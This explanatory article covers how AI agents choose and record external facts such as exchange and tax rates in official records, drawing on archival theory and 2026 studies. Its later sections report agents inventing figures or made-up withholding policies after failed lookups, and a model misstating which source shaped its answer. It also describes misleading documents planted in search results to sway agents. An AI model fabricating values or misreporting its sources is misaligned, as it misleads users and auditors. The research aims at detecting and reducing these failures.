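# Provenance and authority of external facts that AI agents write into official records

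## Outside facts, official records and what authority means

Organisations treat records like ledgers, case files and registers as their own statements of fact. Many of the values in them come from outside, such as exchange rates, tax rates, market prices and the legal definition of a small company. Clerks have long looked these up by hand, and programmers have set up software to take some of them from a fixed supplier. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web search or a database connection to carry out a task over several steps, can now both look up these values and record them. The provenance of such a value is the account of where it came from, which is separate from its authority, meaning what entitles it to a place in the record.

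Take an invented case. A US company receives a €250,000 invoice from a supplier in Lyon, and an agent has the job of booking it in dollars. The agent searches and finds three rates, all of them true. If the company pays the supplier on the last day of the month, the choice works out like this:

| Rate | Dollars per euro | Ledger entry | Exchange loss on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction date | 1.10 | $275,000 | $5,000 |
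| Monthly average | 1.08 | $270,000 | $10,000 |
| Month end | 1.12 | $280,000 | none |

The company pays out $280,000 in every row, but the exchange rate changes how much of that sum it reports as the cost of the goods and how much as a currency loss. Accounting standards narrow the choice of rate, and a company's own policy usually settles the rest, but the agent may have consulted neither. If the agent picked 1.08 because a page of monthly averages came up first in its search, nobody at the company chose the rate, and the order of the search results determined the company's reported costs.

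The dollar figure in this ledger is an official record, meaning an entry that an organisation treats as its own statement of fact and acts on. The rate used to calculate it is an external fact, a value or definition that originates outside the organisation. Copies of the entry will soon appear in a budget spreadsheet and a draft tax return. When copies disagree, the company uses the value in its system of record, here the general ledger. This rule doesn't help when the ledger itself is wrong, and it can make things worse, because people will then change correct copies to match the ledger.

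Provenance covers where a value started, who supplied it and what happened to it on the way. Authority is a source's standing to determine what a record should contain. The agent's entry could have excellent provenance, with the web page, the rate and the time of retrieval all recorded, and still rest on a source that nobody at the company had given any authority. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a related distinction between what an organisation's agents stored and which claims the organisation can legitimately make about it, and notes that the organisation may need to reconstruct both. A log might support the claim that the agent retrieved 1.08 from a certain page, but the claim that 1.08 is the company's rate would need other support.

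### Authority, accuracy, credibility and authenticity

Archivists worked out most of the useful distinctions long before AI agents existed. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Luciana Duranti defined a reliable record as one that people can treat as the fact it is about. A reliable certificate of citizenship, for example, can stand in for the fact that someone is a citizen. Duranti attributes this reliability to a complete form, usually with at least a date and a signature, and a controlled procedure for making the record. Employees can safely act on a signed memo routed to them by the records office. If the manager sends the same memo directly by e-mail, without these controls, the recipient should check it first.

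Authenticity is different from reliability. A record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be and no one has tampered with it or substituted another since its completion. Duranti warns that proving a record authentic does not make it more reliable. If no procedure governed the making of an electronic message, adding a seal or time stamp afterwards can make the message authentic, but it still cannot stand for a fact. Cryptographic hashes in an agent's log have the same limit. A hash can show that the $270,000 entry has not changed since Tuesday, but not whether the agent should have used the monthly average.

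A record is accurate if its content is true. In the archival sense, the only way to establish this is to analyse the content, according to the *accuracy* entry in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a long-running research programme on digital records. Few readers of a ledger do that. They presume that a record is truthful once it looks reliable and authentic, and Duranti regards this presumption as general among literate civilisations. In *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, Duranti (2022) argued that societies need to trust records implicitly, without examining each one. Duranti also explained in this lecture that archival science counts even a forgery as authentic with respect to an organisation that trusted it in its ordinary business. By that standard, a ledger full of badly chosen exchange rates is an authentic record of the rates the company relied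 on.

A source is credible when its audience believes it. A popular currency-conversion site is highly credible, and probably deserves to be, but it has no authority over what goes in a company's books.

Authority comes closest to Duranti's reliability, but it involves two parties. An outside source needs standing to supply the value, and someone inside needs standing to make the entry. *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) covers the inside party by requiring that a record's author have both the authority and the capacity to issue it. The article also describes a failure of control over record-making. A Canadian inquiry into the country's military deployment to Somalia found blank entries and missing and duplicate serial numbers in the message logs at defence headquarters. Investigators could neither show nor rule out tampering, partly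 because the operations centre had no standard procedure for the log. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record, without needing proof that any particular entry was false.

An agent fits this scheme awkwardly. The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) separates a record's author, the person competent to issue it, from its writer, the person competent to articulate its content. An agent that books an invoice does something like the writer's job, but it does not currently qualify as the author. In *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, Duranti (2025) told a conference in Marburg that under existing frameworks AI systems are not the authors responsible for the actions that records document.

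Computers have produced official records for decades without anyone signing each line, and archival theory allows for this. In a 2012 passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, Duranti and Corinne Rogers noted that in digital forensics, the reliability of a document stored by a computer points to a reliable person, while the reliability of a document generated by a computer points to reliable software, though it can also point to both. An ordinary exchange-rate feed passes this test fairly easily because an accountant chose the supplier and the date rule, and a programmer fixed both in code. An agent that searches afresh for each invoice may apply a different rule each time, in which case nobody can point to a past decision, even if the software runs well.

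Duranti recounts that officials in Roman municipalities transcribed private agreements into public registers, and that the copies could be more reliable than the originals because of the public procedure behind them. Entering an outside figure in a company's ledger gives it standing in much the same way. The figure looks just as official when an agent copies it without any such procedure.

### Three kinds of external fact

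How a wrong source does its damage depends on what makes the fact true in the first place.

Some facts are true because an authority declares them. When a legislature sets a sales tax at 20%, its act makes the rate 20%. The philosopher John Searle calls such an act a Declaration, a speech act that, in the definition quoted by The New York Review of Books, changes the world by declaring that some state of affairs exists. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle holds that declarations create all institutional facts. That is a strong claim, but it easily covers tax rates and legal thresholds. A single text settles facts like these, regardless of what other sources agree on. If forty accountancy blogs still carry last year's rate, an agent that follows them writes a false entry, which any tax inspector can disprove by checking the statute.

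Trades produce a market price, and the source only reports it. Two honest sources can disagree slightly because they sampled different trades or recorded the price at different times. Errors can therefore be large or small, and other observations can expose them. If five feeds put the euro near $1.10 and a sixth has $1.01, the sixth probably contains a digit error.

Even authoritative publishers make errors of that sort. In late 2018 and early 2019, some of the European Central Bank's PDF files of past exchange rates carried incorrect figures. An August 2019 version of the ECB's *Euro foreign exchange reference rates* page lists ten affected dates and states that the web, CSV and XML versions were correct throughout. An agent that used one of those PDFs would have had the wrong number, even though the file was authentic and came from the proper institution.

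Statistical offices and trade bodies publish definitions and classifications that determine, for example, whether a contractor on a nine-month contract counts as an employee, or whether a software subscription is an IT cost or an office cost. Unless a law imposes one of them, the organisation chooses which to adopt. An agent that uses the wrong definition may still write nothing false. If it counts March's staff by the labour ministry's definition and April's by a trade body's, each number is defensible, but the two can't be meaningfully compared. These errors are probably the hardest to catch, because anyone who checks a figure against its source will find that it matches.

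The invoice's three exchange rates are observed facts, and all are accurate. But the agent also needed a definition of "the dollar value of a foreign invoice", which the company has to adopt and which no further search for rates could have supplied. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deliberately leaves a similar gap. It has no official exchange rate and, according to its page *Translating foreign currency into U.S. dollars*, generally accepts any posted rate that the taxpayer uses consistently. Under that test, using any one of the three rates is less risky than switching between them, as an agent would if it used the transaction-date rate for one invoice and the monthly average for the next.

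### The European Central Bank's disclaimer

Others can give a source much more authority than its publisher claims for it. Central banks across Europe confer at around 14:10 Central European Time each working day, and the European Central Bank (ECB) posts the resulting euro rates at about 16:00. On its *Euro foreign exchange reference rates* page, the ECB says it publishes the rates "for information purposes only" and strongly discourages using them for transactions. Taken at face value, this warning seems like a reason to keep the rates out of a ledger.

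When the ECB (2015) strengthened its warning against using its reference exchange rates for transactions, its stated aim was to separate them from the fixings that traders use as benchmarks, in line with international recommendations on benchmarks. The usual worry about a fixing is that someone with a large order tied to it can gain by pushing the market at the moment of measurement. The bank therefore moved publication from about 14:30 to about 16:00 from July 2016, well after the 14:15 snapshot it then used to set the rates. It said it would consider delaying publication further, potentially until the next business day, if trading tied to the rates did not decline substantially.

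The same press release says, without disapproval, that the rates are often used for companies' annual financial statements and for tax returns. The bank's 2019 page also offered developers a sample script, with a comment marking where they could insert each rate and currency code into their own database, but the comment doesn't mention a date or source. So booking the Lyon invoice at the ECB's rate is ordinary use, while a contract to buy €250,000 at that rate is the sort of thing the bank discourages. An agent that read the one-line warning without this background might refuse a routine ledger entry, or it might dismiss the warning as boilerplate and use the page's rate to price a currency deal.

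EU law gives the ECB's exchange rates an authority that the bank does not claim for them. Under Article 91 of the EU's directive on value added tax (VAT), in *Title VII Taxable Amount*, the default is the latest selling rate on a country's most representative exchange market, but member states must accept the latest ECB rate instead. *Article 366* of the same directive, in the consolidated text published by Better Regulation, requires certain sellers based outside the EU to use the ECB's rate. If their sales were in other currencies, they must convert the figures on their VAT return at the rate for the last day of the tax period.

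The choice of exchange rate can also determine which rules apply. *Exchange rate*, a guidance page from Spain's Agencia Tributaria (tax agency), covers an EU import scheme for goods worth up to €150. Sellers must use the ECB's rate for the day of payment to check whether a sale falls under the scheme. With the rates from the invented invoice, a $165 parcel would qualify at 1.12 (€147.32) but not at 1.08 (€152.78).

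The authority in these cases comes from the directive, and its wording matters as much as the name of the source. For example, a tax period may end on a Saturday, when the ECB publishes no rates. Under Article 366, the seller uses the rate from the next day of publication, normally Monday. Under Article 91, the seller uses the latest rate published when the tax becomes chargeable, which for a Saturday sale is Friday's. Until about 16:00 on a working day, the latest rate is still the one from the previous day of publication. "Use the ECB rate" is therefore an incomplete instruction for an agent. A company that wants to give a source authority itself also has to set a date rule and a fallback, for instance in a source register, which lists the source that governs each field.

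The fallback is easy to leave out because most sources publish for years without a break. The ECB suspended its rate for the Russian rouble when it could no longer set one that represented the market, and its last rouble rate is from 1 March 2022. Under a literal reading of Article 91, an agent would still use that rate to convert a rouble invoice in December 2026.

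## How agents choose between sources that disagree

When an agent searches for a figure, the software around the model copies the results into its prompt as text. If one page gives a tax rate of 20% and another gives 19%, the model receives both, with whatever names, dates and addresses the software kept. It then assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and one figure is more probable than the other. This process has no step that identifies the governing source, meaning the one the organisation has decided to follow for that field, so unless an instruction or document in the prompt names it, the outcome depends on other cues. Researchers have mostly tested the source's name, how often a value appears, where it sits in the prompt, and how well it fits what the model learned in training.

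### Measuring the effect of a source's name

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, with no right answer that a model could have learned in training. They also invented the sources, which were a civil registry in a fictional town, a local newspaper, a private person with a common name, or a social media account. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and required each to answer A or B.

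Their metric compares the model's answer before and after the sources are named:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.39 and answer B 0.36, with the rest spread over other words. Counting only A and B, A's share is 0.39 / 0.75, or 52%. The researchers then label the table containing A as coming from the civil registry and the table containing B as coming from a social media account, and A's share rises to 67%. The source preference for this pair is +15 percentage points. They average this over all the pairs, showing each in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first table. A source preference is only a shift in probability, and it doesn't always change the answer. Here A was already ahead, but if its share had started at 40%, the same shift would have raised it to 55% and changed the answer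 from B to A.

All 13 models shifted towards tables that named a source over tables that didn't. Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, with private people and social media accounts together at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government sources and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

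Asking a model which source it considers more credible is an unreliable way to learn which one it will favor. Across 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the stated preference was in the same direction as the measured one but stronger in 139, and significantly reversed in 38.

The team also added a third option, "Can't be answered". That is the sensible reply when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source, but nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. Qwen2.5-32B, the most cautious model, gave it 59%, which fell to 46% when the sources were named. An agent that behaved like most of these models while keeping a ledger would enter one of the two figures without recording the conflict.

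### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then set a government source against social media accounts that had a numerical advantage. They arranged that advantage in three ways and measured how far each moved the models from their original preference:

| How the social media value appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
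| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

When the prompt contained two copies of the table, every model switched to the social media value, even if both copies came from the same account. When two accounts appeared above a single copy, the models kept the government's value. The models were therefore swayed mainly by the repeated text, and a second account added little. A careful clerk would do nearly the opposite, because a second source adds evidence only if it didn't copy the first. In the earlier example of forty accountancy blogs with last year's tax rate, the blogs could outweigh the statute by filling more of the prompt. Someone could also fake such agreement.

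Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition but usually failed to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to match the original model's answers to prompts without repetition, even when the copy's own prompt showed one of the tables twice. A fifth of the training weight was given to keeping the copy's ordinary answers the same.

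Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the repetition effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source disagreed with an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training had used only newspapers and private people, so it also worked on new types of source. But it makes a model consistent with its existing preferences, whether or not they are good, and the researchers tested it on only one small model. They acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this experiment, but copies on the real web are often reworded.

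Repeated claims seem to sway models almost as much when they are reworded. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to contested yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents, although it took slightly more paraphrases than distinct documents to change an answer.

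Research agents, which run many searches and write a report, may be less sensitive to the number of copies. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents for several such agents, including Gemini Deep Research. They found that one document was often enough to mislead an agent and that adding more had limited influence.

### Position and prior knowledge

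The evidence on how the order of sources affects a model's answers is more mixed. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open-weight models 920 health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect document. Reversing the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. On average, the models were right 82.5% of the time with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. Naphade also found an advantage for early documents. But Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found that evidence placed later generally had more influence in seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The direction of the bias probably depends on the model and the layout of the prompt, so a developer can't fix it by always putting the best source first.

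Newer systems may have less of this problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering show less position bias across multiple documents. Zhu and colleagues found that search rank had limited influence on research agents. In the invented Lyon invoice, the agent took the 1.08 exchange rate because it came up first. That example therefore fits an agent that stops searching early better than one that reads all three rates.

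Carletti and colleagues also varied the dates and reliability of the evidence. Models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they heeded signs that a source was incomplete or corrupted. The newest figure is often right for a tax rate, but an invoice that must be booked at the transaction-date exchange rate still needs that rate when it is processed later. The largest failures came when an external forecasting tool contradicted the data in the prompt. Some models followed the tool almost every time, even though the data clearly pointed to the right answer and the prompt stated that the tool had used the same data. An agent that gets a figure from a currency converter could make a similar mistake, though the study did not test one.

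A model can also stick to what it learned in training when documents contradict it. Naphade found that, across ten Llama and Qwen models, evidence generally had less effect on the larger ones, although size explained less than half of the variation. A model that had seen the old tax rate thousands of times in training might not readily adopt the new one from a single page.

A model's own account of which source determined its answer, such as a note in an agent's log that it relied on a statute, is also weak evidence for an auditor. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had most influenced its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, while guessing would have scored roughly 11% with about nine documents per question.

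### Preferences for real sources

Real publishers and websites have reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news outlets, academic venues and online shops by attaching different source names to content with the same meaning. Several models had strong preferences that depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers.

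The models' preferences were less consistent when the same source appeared under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. Models also tended to treat a source described as "established in" a given year differently from one described by the equivalent age in years. In a test with real news about 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' labels changed which stories the models selected, and an instruction not to favour any source did little to prevent this. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted brand.

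In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers to agents that ran their own web searches, using 12 models. They matched items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

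The preference was often strong enough that the agent chose a worse item over a better one. The researchers paired items where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the agent picked the worse item 68% of the time at the median, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Part of this could reflect real differences between the items, so the researchers also swapped the site names and kept the content fixed. Items did better under the preferred name for every model in every domain, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

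Training can produce preferences like these, so that a model favors a site that is usually better even when that site has no advantage. The team invented some retailers and trained three small models on pairs of products in which one retailer had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards the models chose that retailer in 70% to 75% of comparisons between equally good products. When the training split was 50:50, they chose it about 50% of the time.

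Agents rely more on a source's name when information is missing. When a shopper specified a price and the listings omitted it, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred retailer by saying it was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both listings, all five models they tested chose the preferred retailer less often. Its share fell from 87.6% to 59.3% for Tulu-3-8B, but only from 96.4% to 93.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Telling the models that the web address had no relation to the price had little effect.

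Exchange-rate pages often omit when a rate was quoted, or whether it is a buying, selling or middle rate. If agents treat these gaps as they treat a missing price, they will assume that a reputable page has the kind of rate they need. Including the date, unit and rate type with each retrieved figure should reduce guessing, though the shopping results suggest it won't remove agents' preference for reputable pages.

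### An official name is a poor guide to the governing source

A preference for government sources would often help with records. But the ranking in Schuster and colleagues covers kinds of source, and they did not test whether a model can tell which of two government agencies has authority over a question. A French tax rate on a Spanish agency's website, for example, comes from a government source, but one with no authority over French tax. The topic-sensitive choices in Khan and colleagues come closer to recognising this kind of authority, since a medical journal is a better authority on medicine than on computer vision. Choosing by topic still doesn't account for the organisation's own policy. If a company's policy is to book invoices at a commercial supplier's monthly average exchange rate, the European Central Bank's rate is the wrong one to use, even though it looks more official.

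Attributing a false claim to an authoritative source can also make it more persuasive. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the named source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. When claims were worded in absolute terms, however, a more prestigious source moved the models away from them.

The 13-model study also applies only partly to today's agents. The models were small by current standards, did no step-by-step reasoning, and in the main tests had to pick one of two answers. A current agent can search again, read the company's policy or ask someone. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how to choose which source to trust when sources conflict as an open research question. It proposes tests that specify in advance which source should prevail and mix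 genuine updates with plausible false ones. Researchers could then distinguish a model that switches answers when it should from one that is easy to persuade.

### Results on newer agents

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents on 100 questions whose answers they could work out from underlying records such as shipment logs. Adding one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4 was less likely to adopt the false answer from a dubious source, but no more likely to adopt it from an official report than from a trade review. Of the questions it had previously got right, it switched to the false answer in 54.3% when the document was a hedged, anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it was a trade review and 82.7% when it was an official audit report.

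GPT-5.4 could usually reason correctly when it received all the records directly, along with the false document, answering 91 of the 100 questions correctly. When it had to search, the false document cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100, and instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67.

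Conflicts inside an organisation are a closer match for the problem of records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplaces in which people corrected a figure in one place and left the old one elsewhere. On questions about conflicts between sources, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.3% with 10 retrieved records and 55.2% with 50. Poor retrieval partly explains the low scores, since even the 50 records included only 57% of the relevant evidence on average across the benchmark. Other errors came from choosing the wrong source. For example, a model was asked what a deadline had been before it was revised and gave the revised deadline, although the earlier one was in the records.

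*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on recent frontier models. The researchers work at Eon, which developed the benchmark, and their results come from a single simulated company. Six models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tried every question three times in each of two agent programs. In one question, two sales systems recorded different amounts for the same deal, and a field on one of the records listed the other system as the system of record. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six runs and GPT-6 Astra in one of six, while the other four models failed every time.

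Two further questions had no such field. In one, the agent had to notice that one of two project plans had stopped changing. In the other, it had to notice that only one of several renewal offers was still valid on the day the customer signed. Only one of 72 runs on these questions produced a correct answer, and it came from one of the weaker models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made fewer tool calls on these questions than on the rest of the benchmark, and never declined to answer. The benchmark includes no results for people using the same systems, so the questions may simply be hard.

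Claude Fable 5.1 found the governing record every time a field named it, but never when it had to work it out from dates. Gruenbaum and colleagues propose giving agents a written store of the facts that employees learn in their first weeks, such as which system holds the committed amount, but have not yet measured how much this would help. A source register would serve the same purpose for outside figures.

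## Right figures for the wrong question, and figures no source gave

An agent can consult the governing source and still write a wrong figure, even when no one has planted false information. The page may list last year's value next to this year's, and the agent may copy the wrong one. The software that fetches the figure may drop part of the request, or it may return nothing and the agent may make up a figure.

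### True values applied to the wrong question

The University of Hong Kong appointed 108 new academic staff in 2023 and 123 in 2024. When asked for the 2024 figure, an agent running on Tongyi Deep Research, an open-weight model built for web research, found the 2023 figure and answered 108. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this case and uses its title as the name for the error, in which an agent takes true evidence about one question as the answer to a closely related one.

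The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had a model change one detail in each, such as the year, a qualifier or the attribute requested, so that the answer also changed. A separate check accepted a rewrite only if evidence supported the new answer, the old answer no longer fitted, and the question had a single answer. For each question, the researchers then wrote ten records that looked like ordinary lookup pages and gave the rewritten question with its answer. They gave the agent the original question, ranked these records together with the real search results by similarity to the agent's query, and returned the top ten.

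Across 12 pairings of three models with four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi had the largest drop, 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0% on xbench, a set of search questions. In every pairing, the agent sometimes gave the neighbouring question's answer, at rates from 5.0% to 36.3%. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on xbench. In a sample of 100 runs, it opened an added record twice, while Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9.3 points, perhaps because a nearby answer can also serve as a clue.

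Repetition strongly sways models, so ten records about one neighbouring question make for a severe test. When the ten came from several neighbouring questions, Tongyi gave the answer to one of those questions 15.0% of the time instead of 20.2%. The records were also not all true. Human annotators checked 40 rewrites and found every new answer wrong for the original question, as intended, but could confirm only 34 as right for the rewritten one. Still, the web has many true answers to neighbouring questions about tax thresholds and exchange rates, with a page for each year, country and currency.

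Records with a labelled answer field misled Tongyi somewhat more often than the same facts in prose, on 23 of 100 questions compared with 19. Rate tables and currency converters present their values in a similar labelled form. Neighbouring records were adopted 15% of the time when they turned up late in a search, compared with 9% when they turned up early.

Misinformation filters can't catch these errors. They rate a source's reliability or test whether a statement is true, and a correct staff count for 2023 passes both tests. The error is that the statement doesn't answer the question, so a check has to compare the two. Removing the page wouldn't solve the problem, because someone else may need the 2023 figure.

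Zhang and colleagues tried such a comparison by instructing GPT-5 mini to keep the question's constraints fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. Adoption of the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, well below the roughly 64% the model scored without the added records. The model seems to have replaced some neighbouring answers with other wrong ones.

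An agent can also mismatch details other than the year. In another test, Tongyi identified the right person from a set of clues and then gave the name of that person's brother. An agent could make a similar mistake with exchange rates, because publishers quote them in both directions. A rate of 1.10 dollars per euro is the same as 0.909 euros per dollar, and an agent that multiplied by the second number would record the invoice from Lyon at about $227,000 instead of $275,000.

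### Tools that fail without reporting it

Agents get many outside figures through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program query another. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns something incomplete, altered or ambiguous without adequately notifying the agent or user. For example, an API might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 biology databases and related tools; 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects an API to an agent. They had chosen tools with documented signs of trouble, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

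Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give a compact example from a commercial people-search service. Each of these four requests sought vice presidents, and the first three also specified companies with 51 to 200 employees:

| Seniority requested | Company size requested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

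The service reported success every time. It accepts "vp" but returns nobody for "vice_president", and it requires a comma between the two company sizes. When the request used a hyphen, the service ignored the size limit, so the last two totals are identical. A careful reader might question the zero, but 160,884 looks plausible.

Li and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors and found that whether a bad request produced an error depended on how the vendor had published its rules. All 111 bad requests produced an error when the specification stated the accepted values in a form that software can check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a sentence of description stated them. In 2,501 public API specifications, only 15.2% of parameters had any rule that software could check, and the rest had only a description or nothing at all.

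The researchers then gave ordinary tasks to 12 models and let them use the live services. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty response. In 41% of these, it told the user that there were no matching records, and in 28% it did so without any caution. In 12% it invented a figure. After a search returned nothing, one model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Agents retried with a different term in only 11 runs, and none of the retries worked because the models tried synonyms that didn't include the accepted term.

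These percentages describe what happens once a tool has failed. The researchers deliberately chose parameters whose accepted terms the vendor enforced but had not fully published, and they saw no silent empty responses when they repeated the experiment with two more vendors. They disclose as a competing interest their affiliation with the company whose service they used to reach the vendors. A simple repair, listing the accepted terms in the specification, cut failures on the worst parameter from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

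One of the two extra vendors documented a car's condition as "used or new", although its service also recognised certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible but wrong listings. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. An agent that needs a middle exchange rate from a service that documents only buying and selling rates might similarly use one of those without saying so.

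A tool can also return a complete, well-formed result that is wrong. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) used a program to alter the results that data tools returned to agents. In one task, the sales table showed that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the result the agent received attributed that amount to Store A. The table itself stayed correct, so the agent could have found the error by looking again. In three agent frameworks running a GPT model, agents solved 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when the results were unaltered. The alterations lowered those rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

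Checking whether the number is plausible doesn't help in the Store A case, because $450,000 is the right amount. The agent has to go back to the row that links the amount to the store. Repeating a lookup helps only if it returns better data the second time. When the program altered just the first result, running the task again and keeping the second answer raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success from 89% to 100%. Telling the second run to verify the first answer raised it only to 90%. In a separate test on 24 tasks, fresh attempts were right 48 times out of 48 with clean data and never with data that remained fully corrupted. Rerunning a query can therefore fix a temporary error, but an outdated rate table will give the same wrong rate every time.

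### Values supplied after a failed lookup

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model does immediately after a lookup fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a bank account or the stock of a product. The model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. Because the systems were fictional, the model had no other way to get the answer.

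The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer. The model either asserted a value or invented a reason for withholding one, such as a policy against sharing balances, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the system prompt. The rate was highest with the prompt that CrewAI, an agent framework, ships to developers. The researchers examined the prompts of nine such frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

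Whether the tool reported its failure mattered most. With the researchers' standard prompt, the fabrication rate was 14.1% overall but zero when the tool returned an error or a timeout. When the tool reported success, the rate was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for corrupted values, 18.6% for stale ones and 8.1% for empty results. The researchers also counted it as fabrication when a model passed on the unusable content itself, such as an account balance of "#Zx!!", which probably accounts for part of the high rates for redacted and corrupted values. Passing on such content is less dangerous than inventing a figure, because a ledger that accepts only numbers would reject "#Zx!!" but accept an invented $4,182.30.

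A short addition to the prompt cut the rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. It listed what counted as a failed retrieval and required the model to write a line with the retrieval status, OK or FAILED, before answering. Instructions to verify the tool's output without this line left the rate at 4.5% to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The addition also worked in prompts from three existing frameworks, though less completely. CrewAI's rate, for example, fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers held back for testing. Every lookup in the benchmark failed, so these figures don't show how often the addition would make a model reject a good value.

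A clear failure message may help less with facts that a model can remember. Text search tools usually return their closest matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant articles from a copy of Wikipedia and had the search tool report that it found no reliable results. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models declined to answer 83.7% of questions, up from 24.4%, and answered 10.5% wrongly, down from 64.5%.

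The message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer and stronger. They declined to answer 3.2% of the time with it, compared with 1.4% without it. They answered correctly from memory on 39% of the questions and gave a wrong or hedged answer on about 43%. An instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence had more effect, but raised the rate of declining only to 17.3%.

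Answering from memory can help in a conversation about general knowledge, but a value written from memory into an official record has no source anyone can check, even if it is correct. It may also be a year out of date. Models have seen tax rates and published thresholds many times, so these probably resemble Chandradevan and colleagues' Wikipedia questions more than Sethi and colleagues' fictional account balances. An agent whose lookup fails could write last year's rate from memory.

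The tool also has to detect that it has failed. In the main Wikipedia experiment, the researchers knew which questions had no answer and used that knowledge to trigger the message. The strictest automatic detector they tried caught 61% and 71% of unanswerable questions on two question sets, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. Failure is easier to detect when looking something up in a structured table, because the row for the pound on 3 March is either there or missing.

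### Unstated assumptions and substituted evidence

An invoice from a supplier in Toronto might give an amount with only a dollar sign. An agent that assumes US dollars has added a fact that isn't in the invoice, and unless it mentions the assumption, the ledger entry looks the same as one copied from an invoice marked "USD".

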